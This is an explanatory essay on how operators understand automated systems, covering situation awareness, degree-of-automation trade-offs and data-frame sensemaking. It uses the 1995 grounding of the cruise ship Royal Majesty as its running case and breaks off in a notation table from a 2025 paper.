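# Situation Awareness, Sensemaking and Transparency: How People Understand Automated Systems

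## What an operator of an automated system has to understand

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has several terms related to the understanding an operator needs. An operator supervises an automated system and may have to step in. Situation awareness is the state of knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Sensemaking is the process of building, questioning and revising an explanation of events. Transparency is a property of the system, the degree to which its operator can see and predict what it is doing. Each can be present without the other two. An operator can work hard at an explanation and get it wrong, and a ship's navigator can know the ship's position by looking at the coast even when the instruments show nothing useful. AI researchers also use "situational awareness" for an AI model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances,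 which is a different subject.

An operator's work is called supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* defined it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. Thomas Sheridan's *Automation* divided the job into six functions: planning, programming the computer, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. When all goes well, operators spend most of their time monitoring. But regular monitoring can fail, as it did in 1995, when the officers of a cruise ship checked their position every hour for more than a day and still did not know where they were.

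### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The Royal Majesty left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the voyage in its accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The navigator had tested the equipment before departure and found it in perfect order. Once under way, he set the autopilot to follow a programmed track and correct for wind and current, using position data from the satellite navigation (GPS) receiver. At 12:52 the receiver lost its satellites because the antenna cable, which ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, had separated from its connector. Investigators never established why the cable separated. The signal came back briefly at 13:09 but was lost permanently by 13:12.

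The receiver then fell back on dead reckoning, as designed. Starting from the last known position, it estimated each new one from the ship's compass heading and measured speed. This method does not account for sideways drift. An east-northeasterly wind of about 16 knots pushed the ship steadily to the west-southwest, and the autopilot did not correct for the drift because it processed the estimates as if they were satellite fixes. The ship ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal at 22:25 on 10 June, about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island and 17 from where the officers thought they were. This was about 33½ hours after the first loss of signal (the NTSB gives more than 34, which fits the time since departure). No one was injured, and repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

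The receiver signalled the change with a series of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm, that lasted one second in all. It then showed SOL (no valid satellite solution) and DR (dead reckoning) for the rest of the voyage. But its screen measured 3 by 3½ inches and stood on the chart table, away from the central console where the officer on watch spent most of his time. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), who reconstruct the accident from the crew's side in *On Your Watch*, add that the table was behind a curtain and that the letters were about one-sixth the size of the position digits. Nothing changed at the console. The radar screen there showed a map of the planned track and its buoys, and when the master looked at it on the last evening, the ship appeared to be within 200 metres of that track.

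The safeguards failed for reasons that were hard to see from the bridge. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and would sound an alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. Both estimates now came from the same compass and speed log, so they matched and the alarm stayed silent. The receiver also marked its data as "invalid", but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that marker, because its engineers expected a receiver that had lost its satellite signal to send blank or frozen positions. The depth alarm was set to 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3. The NTSB estimated that the usual setting might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning.

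The crew could also have checked the GPS against a nearby Loran-C set, which calculates position independently, using radio stations on land. The Loran-C set showed the correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the GPS error, which must have been many miles by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

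### Cues that the officers missed or explained away

On the evening of 10 June, the chief officer was looking for the BA buoy, which marks the southern entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. At about 18:45, a radar target appeared at the time, bearing and distance he expected, matching the buoy's plotted position on the map. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the target itself. The ship passed it at 19:20, and he told the master that they had passed the BA buoy. The target was probably the AR buoy, which marks a wreck about 15 miles from the BA buoy.

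The second officer took over at 20:00. About half an hour later a lookout reported a yellow light, and soon both lookouts reported several high red lights. The red lights were on Nantucket, whose radio towers are generally out of sight from the traffic lanes. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. The next buoy, the BB, never appeared, but when the master asked about it, the second officer said he had seen it. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the ship sailed on through it. At 22:20 the ship veered without warning. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at a longer range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered hard right rudder, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman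 could respond.

The NTSB judged that these sightings should have overridden the display. It listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the probable causes, followed by the company's failure to train them, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's inaction. Lützhöft and Dekker object that listing what people should have done does not explain what they did. In their account, each officer who received a cue already had a good explanation of where he was and interpreted the cue in light of it. The officers took a matching echo as confirmation of the position and a missing buoy as a quirk of the radar. This agrees with *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study* (Roth, Klein and Ernst, 2021), a review for the US Army, which describes sensemaking as producing expectations that then direct what people look for and notice.

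The argument is persuasive for the chief officer, whose buoy appeared when and where it should have. It is weaker for the second officer, because he reported a sighting he had not made. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that "passing the buoy" may have meant only passing its position to him, but that is a guess about his thinking. The NTSB took the inside view of him at one point. At 20:42 a fishing crew who had noticed a cruise ship in an odd place tried to radio it in English, amid a conversation in Portuguese. The investigators thought it reasonable that he did not respond, partly because the position in the call was some 17 miles from where he believed he was. The second officer's conduct also cannot explain the first 31 hours. Three watch officers and a master all overlooked the same two codes, which points more to the equipment and routine they shared than to four separate lapses of diligence.

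### Modes, and two kinds of knowledge

One thing they shared was a machine with modes, which are settings in which the same system follows different rules. The receiver had a satellite mode and a dead-reckoning mode, and the autopilot had several more. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode*, describe how this flexibility demands more of the supervisor, who has to know more about how the system works and keep track of which mode it is in and what it is doing there.

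Operators can make mode errors through their own inputs. The NTSB cites an Airbus A320 that hit a mountainside near Strasbourg in 1992 after its pilots confused two almost identical displays and entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. On the Royal Majesty, the receiver changed mode without any input from the crew. It kept displaying coordinates in the same size and format, so an officer who went to the chart table for a position still saw one.

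To catch such a change, an operator needs two kinds of knowledge. A mental model is lasting general knowledge of how a system works, including what each mode does. A situation model is the operator's current picture of the system and its surroundings, including which mode is active now. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) made much the same distinction between an operator's long-term knowledge and what she called working storage. Working storage holds the results of predictions and decisions the operator has already made about the process, rather than a copy of the instrument readings, and it takes time to build up. People who controlled a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from automatic control has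 not had that time to prepare.

The officers' mental model was partly right. They understood what SOL and DR meant and had seen both before. But the NTSB found that they probably did not know the autopilot's position alarm could miss some position errors. They had learned from experience to trust the alarm. In earlier months something, perhaps the ship's own superstructure, had occasionally interfered with the satellite signal. The map then jumped about on the radar screen, which the crew called "chopping", and the alarm usually went off. Lützhöft and Dekker think the crew came to believe that a stable map was an accurate one. After the company moved the antenna in February 1995, complaints about chopping fell, and that belief seemed even more reliable. Nothing in the training would have corrected it. The second officer had received three weeks of on-the-job instruction, and the owner had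 not bought the manufacturer's courses.

That mental model led to a situation model that was false but very well supported. The fixes on the paper chart were bound to agree with the map on the radar screen because both came from the same receiver.

### Out of the loop

The watch officer used to gather information about the surroundings and steer by it. The NTSB wrote that on an automated bridge he is "out of the control loop" and passively monitors the equipment. Researchers use "out of the loop" for an operator who has been watching rather than acting and is slow to notice or handle a failure. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) write in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that such an operator may detect the fault late or never, and may then struggle to decide whether and how to intervene. Following an earlier definition, they define being out of the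 loop as the loss of one or more levels of situation awareness.

Passivity alone does not seem to produce the effect. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, which Gouraud and colleagues describe, volunteers worked on a simplified flight simulation. When they monitored the engine display themselves, they caught more than 70 percent of the faults. When automation did the monitoring and they had to track a target and manage fuel at the same time, they caught substantially fewer of its failures. The drop disappeared when watching the automation was their only task. This suggests that people miss failures when other tasks draw their attention away. Waiting probably matters as well. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had twelve volunteers judge the actions of a simulated autopilot for about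 90 minutes, with gaps of 8 to 92 seconds between decisions. The volunteers responded more slowly after longer gaps. The group was small and the waits were short, so the study provides little direct evidence about a day at sea.

Bainbridge explained why this condition is so hard to remove through design. A designer who considers the operator unreliable automates everything possible, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including the hardest cases. The operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation, and skills fade when people do not use them. Watching for a rare fault is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.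 An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone must then notice when the alarm is not working.

Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's findings and from examples in process plants and on flight decks, and it does not measure how often these problems occur. Its argument closely fits the Royal Majesty case. She wrote that making operators keep a log is the classic way to force them to pay attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The master of the Royal Majesty required his officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, and they copied the coordinates from a screen that also showed the letters DR.

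## Situation awareness as knowledge of the present and near future

The officers of the Royal Majesty wrote down the ship's position every hour, so they had plenty of data, but in Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, the operator must also understand what the data mean and foresee what will happen next. Endsley, an American engineer, defined the concept this way in 1988 and published the full model in 1995. Richard Pew adopted her definition in *An Introduction to the Concept of Situation Awareness*, a chapter in a 1994 collection, partly because it also suits systems that do not move through space, such as a nuclear power plant.

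### Perception, comprehension and projection

Endsley's chapter in that collection sets out the same three levels as the 1995 model. Perception (Level 1) means taking in the state and movement of whatever matters to the task, such as other aircraft, mountains and warning lights for a pilot, or machines, parts and backlogs for the operator of an automated factory. Comprehension (Level 2) means combining those pieces to understand what they mean for the operator's goals. For example, a fighter pilot who sees three enemy aircraft close together in a particular place can infer something about their objectives. Projection (Level 3) means using this understanding to foresee what comes next, as air traffic controllers do when they work out which runways will be free and which aircraft might collide.

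A case that Roth and colleagues collected from US Army helicopter crews shows all three levels of situation awareness. An air mission commander was flying a small team of soldiers to a house to capture a man inside. Three minutes away, he saw a wall around the house that had not appeared in the preflight imagery. He knew that the soldiers had no ladders, so he understood that the wall was a serious obstacle. He also foresaw that climbing it or breaking through the gate would give the people inside time to react. Standard procedure was to land outside the wall, where there was plenty of space, and a pilot who saw the wall but did not think about the ladders would have had no reason to depart from it.

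Expertise matters more at the higher levels. Endsley thought a novice might perceive as much as an experienced operator but understand far less of it. Awareness also takes time to build, because a single reading can't show how fast something is changing. Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness*, a guide for practitioners, adds that awareness includes knowing how much time is left before an event happens or someone has to act.

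The three levels are meant to apply to any job, but the elements an operator must know about differ from job to job. Endsley considered it unrealistic to expect one list of elements to serve both a pilot and a factory operator, and she drew up a separate list for fighter pilots. Even within one job, the relevant part of the environment grows and shrinks as the task changes. A pilot may need to keep track of a distant aircraft at one moment and be able to ignore it the next.

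Such a list also provides a standard for judging how much awareness a crew has achieved, which Pew pointed out is impossible without first defining what the situation requires. Experts working at leisure, or after the event, can describe the ideal awareness, but a crew can achieve only part of it, even with well-designed displays, because people can take in only so much information. Pew thought it unfair to judge crews against information they could not practically have obtained.

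### Attention, memory and goals

In Endsley's model, attention is a major limit on awareness. People register simple properties such as colour, movement and closeness all at once, but they have to focus on an object to perceive it properly, and they can focus on only a few things at a time. They must then use working memory, the small store of information in use at the moment, to combine what they perceive with what they already know. Long-term memory holds the mental models that let an experienced operator recognise a familiar pattern almost immediately.

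An operator's goals determine which elements of a situation matter and what they mean. A cloud is an obstacle to a pilot who has to land but useful cover to one who is trying to hide. Goals and mental models also direct the search for information, because operators look for what they expect or need and interpret what they find accordingly.

Pew explains more fully how this can go wrong, using a theory that the psychologists Sanford and Garrod developed to explain how people understand text. At any moment a person is thinking explicitly about very few things. The person also has a larger picture of the current situation, which they are not consciously thinking about but can bring to mind quickly. Everything else they know takes effort or a strong cue to retrieve. A pilot following the glide path to a runway will therefore quickly notice a change in engine noise, because it is part of the picture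 of a landing. A radio message about something unrelated will take longer to understand, and close to touchdown the pilot may not take it in at all.

Pew's example is a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed on take-off from Detroit in the late 1980s because the crew had not set the flaps. They had begun the preflight checklist properly, but air traffic control interrupted them before they reached the flaps. A change of runway and confusion about the taxiway then took up their attention. When the aircraft had trouble climbing, they responded as if the problem were windshear, a sudden change in the wind, because they had been warned of it and its symptoms are similar. Pew adds that the aircraft could have become airborne even without the flaps if the crew had handled it correctly.

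The crew's expectation about the wind shaped how they understood what they perceived, so the three levels cannot be a fixed sequence that always starts with perception. That reading comes partly from Endsley's 1994 chapter, which calls perception "the first step" and the levels "hierarchical phases", but the chapter also describes how memory and expectation guide perception. The levels are better understood as a ranking of how much a person knows. According to Human Factors 101, someone who understands the situation has better awareness than someone who reads data off a screen without knowing what they mean. Endsley's *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) argues that critics have misread the model.

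### Awareness, decision and action

Endsley treats awareness as the main input to a decision, separate from the decision itself. One of her examples is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down a commercial airliner in 1988, killing everyone on board. The ship's procedure was to warn off a hostile aircraft and fire if it ignored the warning. In Endsley's reading, the officers made their mistake earlier, when they judged the airliner to be hostile. They had confusing identification signals and lacked correct information about its changes in altitude. A clearer display of altitude might have helped them, but more training in choosing between options would not have.

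Separating situation awareness from decision making also fits observations of experts. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders at work and rarely saw them deliberate between alternatives. They mostly concentrated on working out what kind of situation they faced, and once they had, a suitable response came to mind from memory. This evidence suggests that designers can improve decisions mainly by helping operators assess the situation.

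But the same evidence makes it hard to separate awareness from the decision, because the commanders seem to have recognised the fire and known what to do almost at once. In *Situation Awareness*, Wickens (2015) strongly endorses the concept but names this distinction as one of three aspects that need discussion. Another is projection, which he considers important and difficult.

Pew also separated awareness from the process of achieving it, which he called situational assessment. Assessment takes effort and competes with the operator's other tasks. Awareness is the result, and it is the part researchers can try to measure. Endsley's theory covers both, but her definition describes the result.

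The Royal Majesty's officers failed at all three levels. They did not notice, or at least did not take in, the letters DR on the receiver. The second officer heard about the red lights but did not work out that they should not be visible from the traffic lanes. The chief officer perceived a radar target accurately but took it for the wrong buoy. All of them projected a safe passage to Boston when the ship was heading for a shoal. Holding their course was reasonable given where they believed they were, so the error again came before the decision. Endsley's model sorts these failures clearly and suggests a different remedy for each. It is less helpful in explaining why the officers became more certain of the same wrong position with each new piece of evidence. The model allows for this, because expectations guide perception, but it does not describe how someone comes to doubt an expectation.

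*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report for the US Air Force, cites a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, in military operations, aviation and other fields. The report does not give the number of studies that looked for this link and failed to find it, so the figure shows that the link is found often but is little evidence of how strong or dependable it is.

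### Awareness of the automation itself

When a machine does part of the work, the operator needs to know about the machine as well as the world outside. In 2023 Endsley divided the awareness people need when working with AI into awareness of the task, of the AI agent, and of their teamwork with it. An officer on the Royal Majesty who knew everything about the weather and the traffic could still have missed the receiver's change of mode, a failure of agent awareness.

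The National Academies report suggests what each kind of awareness might include. Awareness of the task covers current goals, plans and progress. To be aware of the agent, a person would need to know what it is trying to do, what it will do next, how confident it is, whether its data are valid and whether it can handle the job at hand. Awareness of the teamwork includes knowing who is responsible for what. In older systems, this division of work was mostly fixed, so operators could learn it once and keep it in their mental model. If a person and an AI system pass tasks back and forth as conditions change, the division becomes part of the situation, and the operator has to keep track of it.

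The report suggests that this awareness should run in both directions. An AI system might model its human partner's state, and also its own limits so that it could alert the person to step in. The report uses "self-awareness" to mean only that a system tracks its own performance, which implies nothing about consciousness. It presents most of this as an open research question, including whether an AI system performs better when it models its operator.

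When more than one person or agent is involved, Endsley distinguishes team awareness from shared awareness. Team awareness is the extent to which each member knows what he or she needs to know for the job. If two people need the same information, it is not enough for one of them to know it perfectly. Shared awareness is narrower, and is the degree to which members have the same awareness of the information they need in common. For example, an air operations officer and an army officer both need the weather forecast, but one uses it to determine how weather will affect flights, and the other how it will affect troops and supply vehicles.

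For this reason, it is usually better not to show everyone everything. The National Academies recommend displays that fit each role, to avoid overload, with filters that let people see a colleague's information when they need it. Their report cites several studies in which team awareness predicted team performance, and several in which shared awareness did. The National Academies expect mismatches to be common between people and AI systems, because they gather information through different sensors and interpret it differently. Agreement is not enough, however, because a team can agree on something false, as the officers of the Royal Majesty largely did about their ship's position.

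### Whether awareness falls as automation does more

In a 1994 chapter, Endsley predicted that operators of automated systems would still need situation awareness, because somebody has to oversee the system and sometimes take over. But because they would no longer work actively with the information, they would find it harder to maintain that awareness. Pew was more cautious at the time, writing that automation was "alleged to be taking it away".

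Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the prediction in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Volunteers made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions by applying stored rules. The conditions ranged from manual control to full automation. The expert system then failed, and the volunteers had to decide for themselves. Those who had worked with more automation had lower awareness and performed worse after the failure. The losses were smaller with intermediate levels of automation than with full automation, and for years many researchers recommended intermediate levels partly for this reason.

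Later researchers needed a way to compare very different systems, so they adopted the idea of a degree of automation, which measures how much of a task the machine does. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. In a hospital, for example, one system might alert staff to an abnormal symptom, a more automated one might suggest a diagnosis, another might recommend a treatment, and the most automated might deliver the drug through a pump. The degree of automation rises when the machine takes on later stages of this sequence or does more of the work within a stage.

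Christopher Wickens and others expected a trade-off, which they named the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload as long as it works. When it fails, operators who had more of it should do worse, because they have lost awareness. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe how they tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Linda Onnasch led. ("DOA" is the degree of automation.)

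The experiments covered fields as different as air traffic control and process control, and few reported effect sizes, so the team used rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and then ranked the results, treating two results as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They then calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the outcome always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship. Finally, they averaged the correlations across experiments.

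| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on other tasks at the same time | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All five averages point in the predicted direction, but the one for awareness is among the less secure. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the eleven experiments, did not change in four, and rose in two, both by Endsley and David Kaber. The average only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), in a one-sided test that counted only a fall in awareness as evidence. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.10. Because the method treats every non-significant difference as a tie, it may also have missed real effects in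 small experiments. And since it uses only rankings, designers cannot use it to estimate how much awareness an operator would lose.

The meta-analysis also counted some kinds of error as signs of lost awareness, such as following bad advice from the automation or confusing its modes, which makes it less surprising that awareness and performance move together. Still, the individual results support the theory more strongly than the average does. Seven experiments measured both awareness and performance after a failure. In three of them, both fell with more automation. In another three, awareness held steady or rose, and performance hardly changed. In the seventh, performance fell without any loss of awareness. Seven experiments are too few to settle the matter, but this is the pattern to expect if lost awareness is what makes failures hard to handle.

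The team found one condition that made the trade-off worse, which was moving from automation that only supplied or analysed information to automation that chose actions. Among the six experiments that compared the two, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. The team suggested that people who choose actions for themselves stay more aware of the situation. They concluded that no medium level of automation is free of risk, and that operators who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. The advice is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure and the same three researchers ran both.

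It is harder to explain why awareness fell in some experiments and rose in others. Perhaps automation frees up attention, which operators can then use to watch the process or to do something else. That would fit the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which volunteers missed failures only when they had other tasks. But Endsley and Kiris gave their volunteers a single task, and awareness fell anyway. The meta-analysis found no sign that the number of extra tasks mattered.

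### Licensed crews in a nuclear power simulator

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three experiments used experts. Greg Jamieson and Skraaning had already questioned, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, whether such data could support design decisions in complex workplaces. They then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They found that awareness increased with the degree of automation, and found no effect on workload or on how well operators dealt with a fault.

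Eight licensed crews of three operated a full simulation of a nuclear power plant. A computer system guided them through a test of the pressure-relief valves. Each crew worked at four degrees of automation. At the lowest, the crew did every step, and at each higher degree the system did more of the work. In every scenario one valve stuck open, and a further disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown followed. Each time, the stuck valve caused trouble again unless the crew closed another valve to block it. Afterwards the operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers scored these ratings against those of experts. The scores rose steadily with automation, which accounted for 30 percent of the variation in them.

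Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their best objection is that awareness was measured by ratings of importance. An operator can know that the position of a valve is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed, and Endsley's definition requires the operator to know its actual state. The ratings also came at the end, when the operators had had time to work out what had happened, so they may not reflect what the operators knew when the valve stuck. Jamieson and Skraaning counter that the fault kept returning and that operators had to follow it throughout. That makes a memory failure less likely, but a rating of importance still doesn't show that an operator knew the valve's position. The increase in awareness is therefore weak evidence against Endsley's prediction.

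The lack of any effect on performance is harder to dismiss. Wickens and colleagues suggested that eight crews might be too few to reveal one. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series. They again found nothing close to a significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or performance (p = 0.70), and calculated that the larger analysis had a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They also complained of a double standard, because the meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures of awareness.

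Wickens and colleagues also objected that the valve had failed, not the computer system that guided the crews, and a system that helps people manage faults may well help them more when it does more. This describes the experiment fairly, but counting only failures of the automation itself would exclude many real accidents. On the Royal Majesty, a cable came loose, and the receiver then did what its designers intended. The autopilot kept steering, and the crew had no obvious sign of trouble. In the simulator, the computer system could not continue with the procedure when a valve failed to close, so the crews had a reason to look for a fault. The experiment may show that operators cope well when automation stops, without showing how they cope when it continues with bad data.

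The operators rated the more automated versions worse on questions about being out of the loop, and Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight. Ratings can reflect dislike of an unfamiliar system, so they cannot outweigh the performance results. But experienced operators may notice that they are losing track of the situation before it shows in their performance, especially in a scenario that gives them time to recover.

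The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off. It also presented a stuck valve in every scenario, which would have reduced some of the surprise. Even so, crews varied widely in how soon they found the solution, and some never found it. The results from nuclear power also do not all agree. In experiments that compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures, the most automated version improved performance and reduced workload but lowered awareness.

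The two sides differ more in tone than in their conclusions. Jamieson and Skraaning advise designers not to rely on predictions from simple laboratory tasks when building complex systems. Wickens and colleagues call the effect in real workplaces "an open issue for further research". Together, the experiments support a weaker claim than Endsley's original one: more automation can reduce awareness, and probably does in many simple tasks, but there is no reliable rule for how much awareness an experienced crew will lose.

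New reactors make the question more pressing. According to *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025), economic pressures are leading designers of advanced reactors to consider higher levels of automation. Researchers could use such a testbed to run the comparison that the 2020 experiment left out, in which the automation malfunctions but keeps running and they ask operators about the state of the plant during the malfunction.

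## Sensemaking as fitting data to an explanation

Endsley's model does not explain how someone comes to doubt an expectation, and sensemaking researchers start from this problem. They study how people arrive at an explanation of events, why they keep it, and what makes them give it up.

### Weick's seven properties

The American organisational theorist Karl Weick made the idea well known with his 1995 book *Sensemaking in Organizations*, which gave sensemaking seven properties. It is grounded in identity, because what people make of an event depends on who they think they are. It is retrospective, since people work out what is going on by looking back at what they have already seen and done. It is enactive, which means that people's actions create part of the situation they then have to interpret. It is also social and ongoing. People build their accounts from extracted cues, which are small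 details that stand in for a larger whole, and they look for an account that is plausible enough to act on, though it may not be accurate.

Several of these properties fit the grounding of the Royal Majesty well. The officers plotted the receiver's coordinates every hour, producing a paper record that seemed to support the receiver's readings. The chief officer told the master that the ship had passed the BA buoy, so both men came to believe his reading of one radar echo. The account was plausible enough for three watch officers to work from it for more than a day. Identity is harder to apply, because the investigation recorded little about how the officers saw themselves.

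Weick's list describes sensemaking but doesn't predict when a person will abandon an explanation. He studied organisations, and Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) wrote in *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army, that nobody had yet developed the concept from a cognitive perspective. They spent three years trying to do so.

### Data and frames

One of the team was Gary Klein, the psychologist who had studied fire commanders. He and his colleagues developed the data-frame theory. Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006), in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, start from the claim that people always approach events with some viewpoint, however minimal, which they call a frame. A fuller chapter followed in 2007. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on *Klein et al.*, it defines a frame as an explanatory structure that defines things by their relationships to one another. A frame can be a story, a map, a script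 or a plan.

People find a frame by starting from a few striking facts, which the theory calls anchors. One or two anchors suggest an explanation, and people use three or four at most. The frame then determines which other facts are relevant, what they mean and how they are connected. The Army team defined sensemaking as fitting data into a frame while also fitting a frame around the data. A surprise usually starts the process. It stops when the person can explain every important fact and every important part of the frame is clear.

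Commoncog's blog essay *How Experts Sensemake* quotes an example from the 2007 chapter in full. During a US Marine Corps exercise, a young sergeant overlooking a stretch of desert saw an enemy tank take cover and reported it. A brigadier general observing the exercise saw the same tank. He knew that tanks rarely operate alone, so he checked the places from which another tank could cover it, and found a second tank. He continued this way until he had found a whole camouflaged tank company and then its command post. The general found more than the sergeant from the same view because he used his frame, a tank company blocking a choke point, to decide where to look.

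The theory's radical conclusion from cases like this is that there are no raw data. Something in the world becomes data only when a frame gives it a role. The letters DR were on the receiver's screen for most of the voyage, but for an officer who went to the chart table to copy a position, only the coordinates were data in practice.

### The six moves on the bridge of the Royal Majesty

Sieck and colleagues divide sensemaking into six activities, which people can do in almost any order. The officers began their voyage with a frame that was well anchored by tested equipment, a programmed track and a stable radar map.

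People *elaborate* a frame when they accept it and fill in the gaps. The track implied that the BA buoy would appear at a certain time, bearing and distance, so the frame had a slot for it, which the chief officer filled with the echo he saw at 18:45. Elaborating also includes inferring facts that nobody has observed. The second officer's report that he had seen the BB buoy might be an example, since his frame implied that the ship had reached the buoy's position and the buoy had to be there. He might also have been lying to the master, and the theory provides no way to tell which.

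Psychologists would usually call the chief officer's search confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Klein and his co-authors reject the label in their 2007 chapter. They argue that people need a frame to guide their search for information, and that what they find will usually fit the frame whether or not they are biased. This seems true of the chief officer, who looked for a buoy where one should have been. The habit is still risky, though. The same chapter cites a study of intelligence analysts who happened to read misleading articles first, and whose later searches often went wrong as a result.

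People *question* a frame when the facts do not match it, when something odd turns up, or when an expected event does not happen. The master came closest to this when he asked about the BB buoy, but he did not ask about the ship's position, and a false answer satisfied him.

People *preserve* a frame when they explain away data that does not fit it. The Army team calls these explanations "knowledge shields". The second officer used one when he reasoned that the radar had perhaps not picked up the buoy. The team also collected 14 accounts of getting lost while driving from its own colleagues, and called the drivers' version of this habit "bending the map". Misidentifying one landmark leads a driver to misidentify the next, because the driver interprets each new one from a position that is already wrong. The same thing happened on the evening watch, starting when the chief officer mistook a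 wreck buoy for the entrance to the traffic lanes. Preserving a frame is often sensible, though. Radars do miss buoys, and an officer who abandoned his estimate of the ship's position every time an expected echo failed to appear could not navigate.

*Comparing* requires a second frame. In another case from the 2007 chapter, a nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit noticed that a premature baby who had been doing well was limp and barely responded to her mother. The monitors showed nothing wrong. The nurse kept caring for the baby as if she were fine, but watched for signs of infection. As the baby's colour and digestion worsened, infection became the better explanation, and the nurse knew the baby was in trouble before the laboratory confirmed it. Nobody on the Royal Majesty had a second explanation to test. An officer who suspected that the ship had drifted about 15 miles would also have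 expected an echo at 18:45, from the AR buoy. Because the echo fitted both explanations, he would have needed other evidence to tell them apart, such as a position from the Loran-C set on the same bridge.

People *seek* a frame when they no longer have one that works. In the theory's terms, the master was looking for new anchors when he switched on the second radar at a longer range.

*Replacing* a frame means settling on new anchors, recovering previously dismissed facts, and often changing one's goal. Nantucket was the new anchor. The ship was close to the island, so the red lights were on the island's radio towers, and the BB buoy had not appeared because it was miles away. The master's goal changed from keeping to the track to getting away from land, but the change came a few minutes too late.

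With more time, people may replace a frame repeatedly. The 2007 chapter describes an Army captain trying to understand why two helicopters had collided on a night exercise. He first blamed night-vision goggles, then bad weather. When he heard that one helicopter had been carrying a load in a sling, he decided that it had been unable to slow down. But he could not see why the least agile helicopter had been at the back of the formation. He kept asking until he learned that a change of wind had forced the crews onto an approach they had not rehearsed, which put that helicopter last and required a sharp U-turn. The officers, in contrast, settled each time for a guess about the equipment or a claim to have seen a buoy. The captain also had the advantage of knowing that something had gone wrong.

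This account explains the officers' growing certainty, which the three levels of situation awareness do not. It also suggests why the contrary signs had so little effect. Klein and his co-authors argue that people may be unable to look for evidence against a frame until they have a competing one. Someone who sees red lights in the distance will not suspect that the ship is in the wrong place unless they think of a place where there would be red lights.

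### The theory as three functions

In *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Zheng, Miller and colleagues (2025) turned the theory into a formal procedure. They call data "evidence" and frames "hypotheses". A decision maker extracts evidence from raw information, retrieves hypotheses that might explain it, and scores each hypothesis against the evidence.

| Symbol | Meaning |
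|---|---|
| *t* | The current step in the process |
| *I* | All the raw information available |
| *E*ₜ | The set of evidence at step *t* |
| *f*ₜ | The extraction function, which turns raw information into evidence |
| ℋ | The set of all possible hypotheses |
| ℋₜ | The hypotheses under consideration at step *t* |
| *r*ₜ | The retrieval function, which takes the evidence and picks out a subset of ℋ |
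| *H* | Any single hypothesis in ℋₜ |
| *s*(*E*ₜ, *H*) | The score, from 0 to 1, for how well *H* explains the evidence |
| δ | The acceptance threshold, the lowest score that is good enough |
| *H*\*ₜ | The hypothesis with the highest score at step *t* |

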